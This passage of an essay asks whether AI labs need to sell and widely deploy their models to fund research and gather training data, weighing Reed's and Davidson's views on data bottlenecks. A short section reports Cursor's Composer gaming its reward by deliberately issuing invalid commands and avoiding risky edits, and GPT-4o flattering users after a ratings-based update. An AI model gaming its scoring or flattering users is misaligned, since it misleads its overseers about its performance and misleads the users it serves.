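The figure does show that a trailing model has to keep improving, so a lab can't finance its research for years by selling the same one. Preparing each new model for sale takes chips and staff away from research. This is less demanding than having to sell the best model in existence, but it would still hold back a lab that wanted to use all its computing power for research.

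### If every leading lab held back

A lab that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. If all the leading labs withhold theirs, customers can't buy a better model elsewhere. The table gives hypothetical yearly sales for one of two equal labs.

| | Rival sells its best model | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab sells its best model** | $50 billion | $65 billion |
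| **Lab holds back** | $25 billion | $45 billion |

Selling the best model brings in an extra $25 billion if the rival does the same and an extra $20 billion if the rival holds back. The lab has to weigh this against what it would gain by keeping the model for its own research:

- **Less than $20 billion a year.** Both labs sell their best models.
- **More than $25 billion a year.** Both hold back, even if each expects the other to release.
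- **Between the two.** Each lab does best by copying the other, so the market could settle either way.

Labs could each start holding back their strongest models without any agreement between them. Until recently, exclusive use of a model was probably worth little, because AI did little of the research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in the first two months of 2026 and 26% by August. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervised. If exclusive use keeps becoming more valuable, labs could move from releasing models quickly to holding them back, even if what customers want doesn't change. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* predicts that some important systems may never reach the public.

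Buck thinks a single lab could start the change if its AI sped up research enough to give it a clear and lasting lead. The lab would no longer need to release its best models to keep its customers, because even its weaker models would be better than its competitors'.

Other companies could undermine this arrangement. Stratechery argues that Meta should give its models away because it earns its money from advertising, and because a free frontier model would hurt labs that sell theirs. Chinese open-weight developers could also catch up with the models that leading labs sell. But Second Thoughts notes that Chinese labs appear to rely heavily on American models for training data and for ideas about what to work on. If American labs kept their best models private, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down.

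Governments could also limit the gap directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would add a requirement that the public be able to use the model throughout that period. A lab could still test a stronger model in private, but that time would not count toward the waiting period.

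## Whether research needs data from users

A lab that keeps its strongest model to itself also gives up whatever it could have learned from customers' use of it. Under the data argument, this is a serious loss. If AI can't become good at most kinds of work without doing that work for real people and firms, research depends on the spread of AI even if labs have unlimited money.

### Reed's argument

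The fullest version comes from Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, allows that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every other field would quickly follow. The argument has five steps:

1. AI gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. Labs lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work.
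3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't supply what is missing.
5. Labs will therefore get the data only by deploying AI throughout the economy, or by rebuilding parts of the economy themselves.

The first step depends on AI's abilities being uneven. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Labs now add many skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and a scoring rule rewards success. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single observed failure. Reed doubts that labs would pay for such piecemeal work if skills transferred easily between tasks.

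Programming is an exception to the second step because programmers leave the work itself behind as text, while most other workers leave only descriptions of what they did. Claude can write fluent strategy advice for the board game Dominion without playing it well, because its training rewarded advice that looked right rather than moves that won. Reed thinks most jobs are where programming would be if the internet had never existed.

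Reed argues that simulation can't fill the gap because an isolated lab couldn't tell whether its models were really improving. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and Reed expects an isolated AI to raise its test scores without becoming much more useful.

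The other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want through what they buy, so some of the information a business needs doesn't exist until the business offers something for sale, and no simulator, however intelligent, could look it up before then.

The third step is the easiest to dispute. Most jobs have left some useful records, and a person can learn a lot about negotiation from books and a few weeks of watching. How much AI could learn from the same material depends on how efficiently it learns.

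### Learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by pointing to a different weakness. People become useful at work by noticing their mistakes and improving, but a language model loses most of what it has learned when a session ends. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who still could not play well at the first attempt, however good the notes were.

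An AI that kept learning on the job would have an advantage no human worker has, because its copies could pool what they learned. One system would in effect learn every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could produce superintelligence even if algorithms improved no further. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does.

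Diffusion would then cause much of the progress. But this can't start until somebody invents a way for AI to keep learning, which a lab might do without customers. Patel's argument that research depends on adoption is therefore strongest after that invention, while Reed's argument already applies.

If Patel is right, labs will compete for experience as well as sales. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that they may subsidise customers who let models learn from their work and withhold their best models from firms that don't. The lab with the most users would improve fastest and attract still more users. Patel (2025) had been less sure of this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He expected rivals to copy early versions of continual learning, and noted that earlier advantages, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.

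### How use becomes training data

Users can teach a lab something without meaning to. The table shows the main kinds of feedback and their weaknesses.

| What the user does | What the lab can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rates an answer | Which answers people like | People may like flattery |
| Accepts, changes or rejects an edit | Whether the edit was worth keeping | The model may learn to avoid difficult edits |
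| Keeps or abandons finished work | Whether the whole task succeeded | The result may take hours or months to appear |
| Reports a failure | Where the model breaks down | Many failures go unreported |
| Asks for something new | Which skills to work on next | The request doesn't show how to do the task |

Cursor, the coding tool, has published unusually detailed accounts of training on live use. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for making a suggestion is:

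0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores -0.15. The model gets the best score by making a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released a new version and collected fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful and could hardly be learned without users, but is not a new ability to program.

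Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They collect billions of tokens from live sessions, convert users' reactions into scores, update the model and check it for new faults. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a test on users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. If 80 of every 100 edits had remained before, about 82 would remain afterwards. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but the published test doesn't show how long they continue.

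Live feedback also gives a model new ways to exploit its scoring. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor's staff found both problems and changed the scoring.

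OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days and later concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Customers can approve in the moment of answers that don't help them, though Reed treats customers as the only reliable test of an AI's work.

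### What SpaceX gained from Cursor

SpaceX has made the largest known purchase of a company with this kind of data. It agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, according to Fortune (2026), and Cursor (2026) announced in August that the deal had closed. SpaceX had told investors that Cursor's access to programmers' requests, design decisions and workflows could directly improve its models, Free Press Journal reports. SpaceX also got a popular product, its revenue and a team that trains models, so the price doesn't show what the data alone was worth.

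The two companies had already trained a model together. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how programmers work and how agents use software tools. A later version gives some idea of how good a model a lab can build with such data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model scored 46.3% on Cursor's own programming test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.7% but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 51.8%.

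Cursor's data was therefore not enough to put SpaceX first, even on a test that Cursor designed. The comparison can't show that user data is unnecessary, because Anthropic has a large coding business it can learn from. More surprisingly, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% on a test of legal work, against 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although a coding tool's users can't have supplied much legal work. Training on other material probably explains more of that result than Cursor's data does, though a single test may be a poor guide to what lawyers need.

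Cursor itself credits much of its progress to practice in artificial environments. It attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. For Grok 4.5, groups of AI agents built some environments that would have taken hundreds of engineers months. Engineers still specified each problem and how to check the answer. Reed thinks an isolated lab couldn't do this for most other kinds of work.

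### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers the data argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He concedes that a trained model's skills often transfer badly but argues that its learning method transfers well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the program AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both. The network design behind language models was built for text but also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet people can also use it to learn physics.

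A lab could therefore automate AI research first and have the AI invent a much better way of learning. It would then need no more examples of each job than a person does. Davidson sees several ways to get there:

- **Better training methods.** People show that a system can learn from far less data than today's models need.
- **Learning within a task.** Models already learn quickly from material in front of them, and future ones might retain far more of it.
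- **Synthetic data.** An AI could generate many practice examples from a small amount of real experience.
- **New designs.** If today's approach reached a limit, millions of AI researchers could search for a replacement.

The lab could gauge whether a new method would work outside the data centre by developing it on mathematics and programming, then testing it on video games, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. Davidson thinks a method that worked on such different tasks would probably work on real jobs too. The lab could check it on a few jobs before collecting data on the rest.

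Davidson expects two problems to slow the software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. AI learned today's methods from millions of tutorials and programs, which wouldn't exist for methods it invented, so it might use its own methods less well. Once AI surpassed the best human experts, copying them would also no longer improve its training data. More customers would do little to solve either problem, because they would know even less about the new methods than the lab did.

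### Where they part

Reed and Davidson both expect AI to need real data before it can do most jobs well. They disagree about whether a lab can use mostly digital tasks to develop and test a general learning method. Reed doesn't think automated researchers could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, while Davidson thinks digital problems are varied enough.

Davidson's examples support part of the claim. Chess and Go both have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games of each. Doing well at both therefore doesn't show that a method would work where each attempt is slow and people disagree about what counts as success. The design that moved from text to images still needed a great many images, so a learning method can transfer perfectly without needing any less data.

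Human learning is better evidence, because people learn new jobs from few examples. It shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that a lab could discover how to achieve it without trial and error in the real world, which evolution had for hundreds of millions of years. Davidson replies that a lab, unlike evolution, could aim for broad learning and measure its progress.

The evidence on what drove past progress is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite research arguing that most algorithmic improvements have let models learn more from the same data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. Reed cites analyses that instead credit much of the improvement to better data, which Davidson also finds plausible. If so, past efficiency gains are weaker evidence that AI will soon learn from much less data.

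Self-driving cars are the sceptics' best example. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but cars took decades to follow a similar path because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The car's way of learning was therefore as much of an obstacle as the road, so both sides can cite this example. The article concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Davidson's side expects the change to start within months of automated research, and Reed's expects it to take several more years or even decades.

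### Buying experience instead of customers

A lab without data from users can pay people to produce data instead. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models that its AI can learn from. Labs' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions on compute. Labs also use chips to generate data, which by some guesses takes about 20% of their compute. That share of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 would cost about $1.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

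The data budget may be smaller because experts are scarce, not because data matters less. Peter McIntyre runs the environment builder Trajectory Labs, which needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design some of its tasks, and only a limited number are available to hire. He told Transformer that labs that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Patel sees the spending as a sign that labs don't expect their models to learn on the job soon. An AI researcher doesn't need to practise making slides, so a lab that expected to automate research and solve learning afterwards could skip that training. But labs also have to sell products now, so teaching a model to use Excel makes commercial sense even if they expect the skill to be easy to learn in a few years.

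Under Davidson's plan for collecting data after the intelligence explosion, 1,000 people in each job would record their screens and wear cameras for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience of that job. If there were 1,000 kinds of job and each person received $10,000 (both figures are invented), a complete set of recordings would cost $10 billion, about as much as Anthropic's latest quarterly compute bill.

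| Data needed, compared with Davidson's plan | People recorded for four months | Cost at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 million | $10 billion |
| 10 times as much | 10 million | $100 billion |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 billion | $10 trillion |

In the first row, an investor or a parent company could pay for the data, and the lab wouldn't need customers. In the last row, no lab could afford the data, and the only plausible source would be AI already in use throughout the economy. Whether outside capital can replace diffusion as a source of data therefore depends on how efficiently AI can learn, which is disputed.

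Recordings have other limits. McIntyre thinks they are probably too unstructured for today's training methods. They also don't show what would have happened if an AI had tried something the people recorded didn't. Davidson accepts that AI would have to learn some very specific roles by shadowing the person who does them.

### Customers who keep their data

Adoption doesn't automatically give a lab data either. Many businesses buy AI only if the supplier won't learn from their work, and Davidson describes "we will never train on your data" as the winning sales pitch. A lab that learned a firm's methods might end up selling them to the firm's competitors.

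Consumers have been easier to persuade. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its free and paid consumer plans to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, it would keep their data for up to five years instead of the usual 30 days. The change didn't apply to its business plans or to companies that build products on Claude.

Those businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so the customers who do most to fund its research may contribute little to its training data. A lab could sell to every large company and still lack the records that Reed thinks it needs. It would learn something from complaints and feature requests, but much less than from the work itself.

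Mishandling confidential data could make customers even more cautious. Cursor staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for use in training, after engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit introduced its Grok Bot agent in August 2026, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

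Davidson expects many firms to share their data eventually, because AI could create far more value with it than they could alone. A lab could pay a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares. Or it could train a separate model that only that firm could use, which would protect the firm's secrets but prevent the lab from combining what it learned from different firms in the industry. Some managers might still refuse because they want to run their own business, and employees might object to training their replacements. Davidson thinks competition would gradually overcome this resistance once one firm in an industry had adopted AI, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

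Reed concludes instead that if labs need the data, the firms and governments that hold it have more bargaining power than they realise. Labs might respond by entering industries themselves rather than selling AI to the companies already there.

### A lab as its own user

The argument that labs need data from users is weakest for AI research, because a lab can observe that work in-house. When an agent writes a bad experiment, the researcher who asked for it can correct the code, and the lab can see whether the next attempt works. The lab doesn't need anyone's permission to train on the result. Reed accepts that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding, and to some extent in marketing, communications and legal work.

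Staff can also generate a lot of data. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, which is 240 million tokens at an assumed average price of $10 per million. A thousand such researchers would produce 240 billion tokens a day, compared with the billions that Cursor collects for each update of Composer. Only a small part of the researchers' data would be useful for training, and nearly all of it would concern software and AI, but those subjects matter most to the core feedback loop.

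Reed still expects a shortage of data to slow automated research. Research includes choosing promising questions, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters, and experts have never written down much of what they know about it. Davidson agrees that the shortage could significantly delay the start of an intelligence explosion. Records of good research judgement are much scarcer than code, and if skills keep transferring poorly between tasks, labs may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

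But most of that knowledge belongs to the lab's own staff. The lab could record their screens, ask them to explain their decisions and test its models on real projects without selling anything. To improve its hardware, however, a lab would need another company's cooperation. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, wearing a camera and narrating the job, and suspects that AI would need months of such recordings before it could begin. Even then, the lab wouldn't need the public to adopt AI.

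A shortage of user data is therefore more likely to limit the broad capability in Cunningham and colleagues' model than the narrow skill of improving algorithms. A lab could have AI systems that are superhuman at research but poor at running a hospital or a factory.

### How widely AI would have to spread

To learn other kinds of work, a lab may need a few users in each of many fields. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and the next 1,000 to learn less, and doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. Whether this holds depends on how often important situations arise. If each deployment independently has a chance q of encountering a certain situation, the chance that at least one of n deployments encounters it is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

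| How often the situation arises | 1,000 deployments | 10,000 deployments | 1 million deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 of every 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| In 1 of every 100,000 | 1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| In 1 of every million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A thousand deployments would cover most of the situations an ordinary consultant faces. That would be far too few for work in which a rare mistake can kill someone, such as flying an aircraft or prescribing drugs, unless the AI could work out what to do in situations it had never seen.

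Even Davidson's million recorded workers would be only about 0.03% of the world's workforce, so a lab might collect enough data long before AI became part of everyday life. It would need data from many kinds of work more than it would need a large number of customers. One government that used AI in every department, and let the lab learn from that use, might provide more useful data than millions of programmers could.

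Some information would still come only from wider use. A few partner firms can show an AI how to run a shop, but not how millions of shoppers would respond to a new kind of product. Work also changes as AI spreads. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with the point that each round of automation may create new tasks, which a lab can't record in advance. Data from a few firms would then go out of date, and the lab would have to keep deploying its models to update it.

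A rich lab could avoid relying on other firms by running its own businesses. Reed suggests that Anthropic could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. The lab would then need customers for its factories' goods instead of its AI, and the factories would take years and a great deal of money to build.
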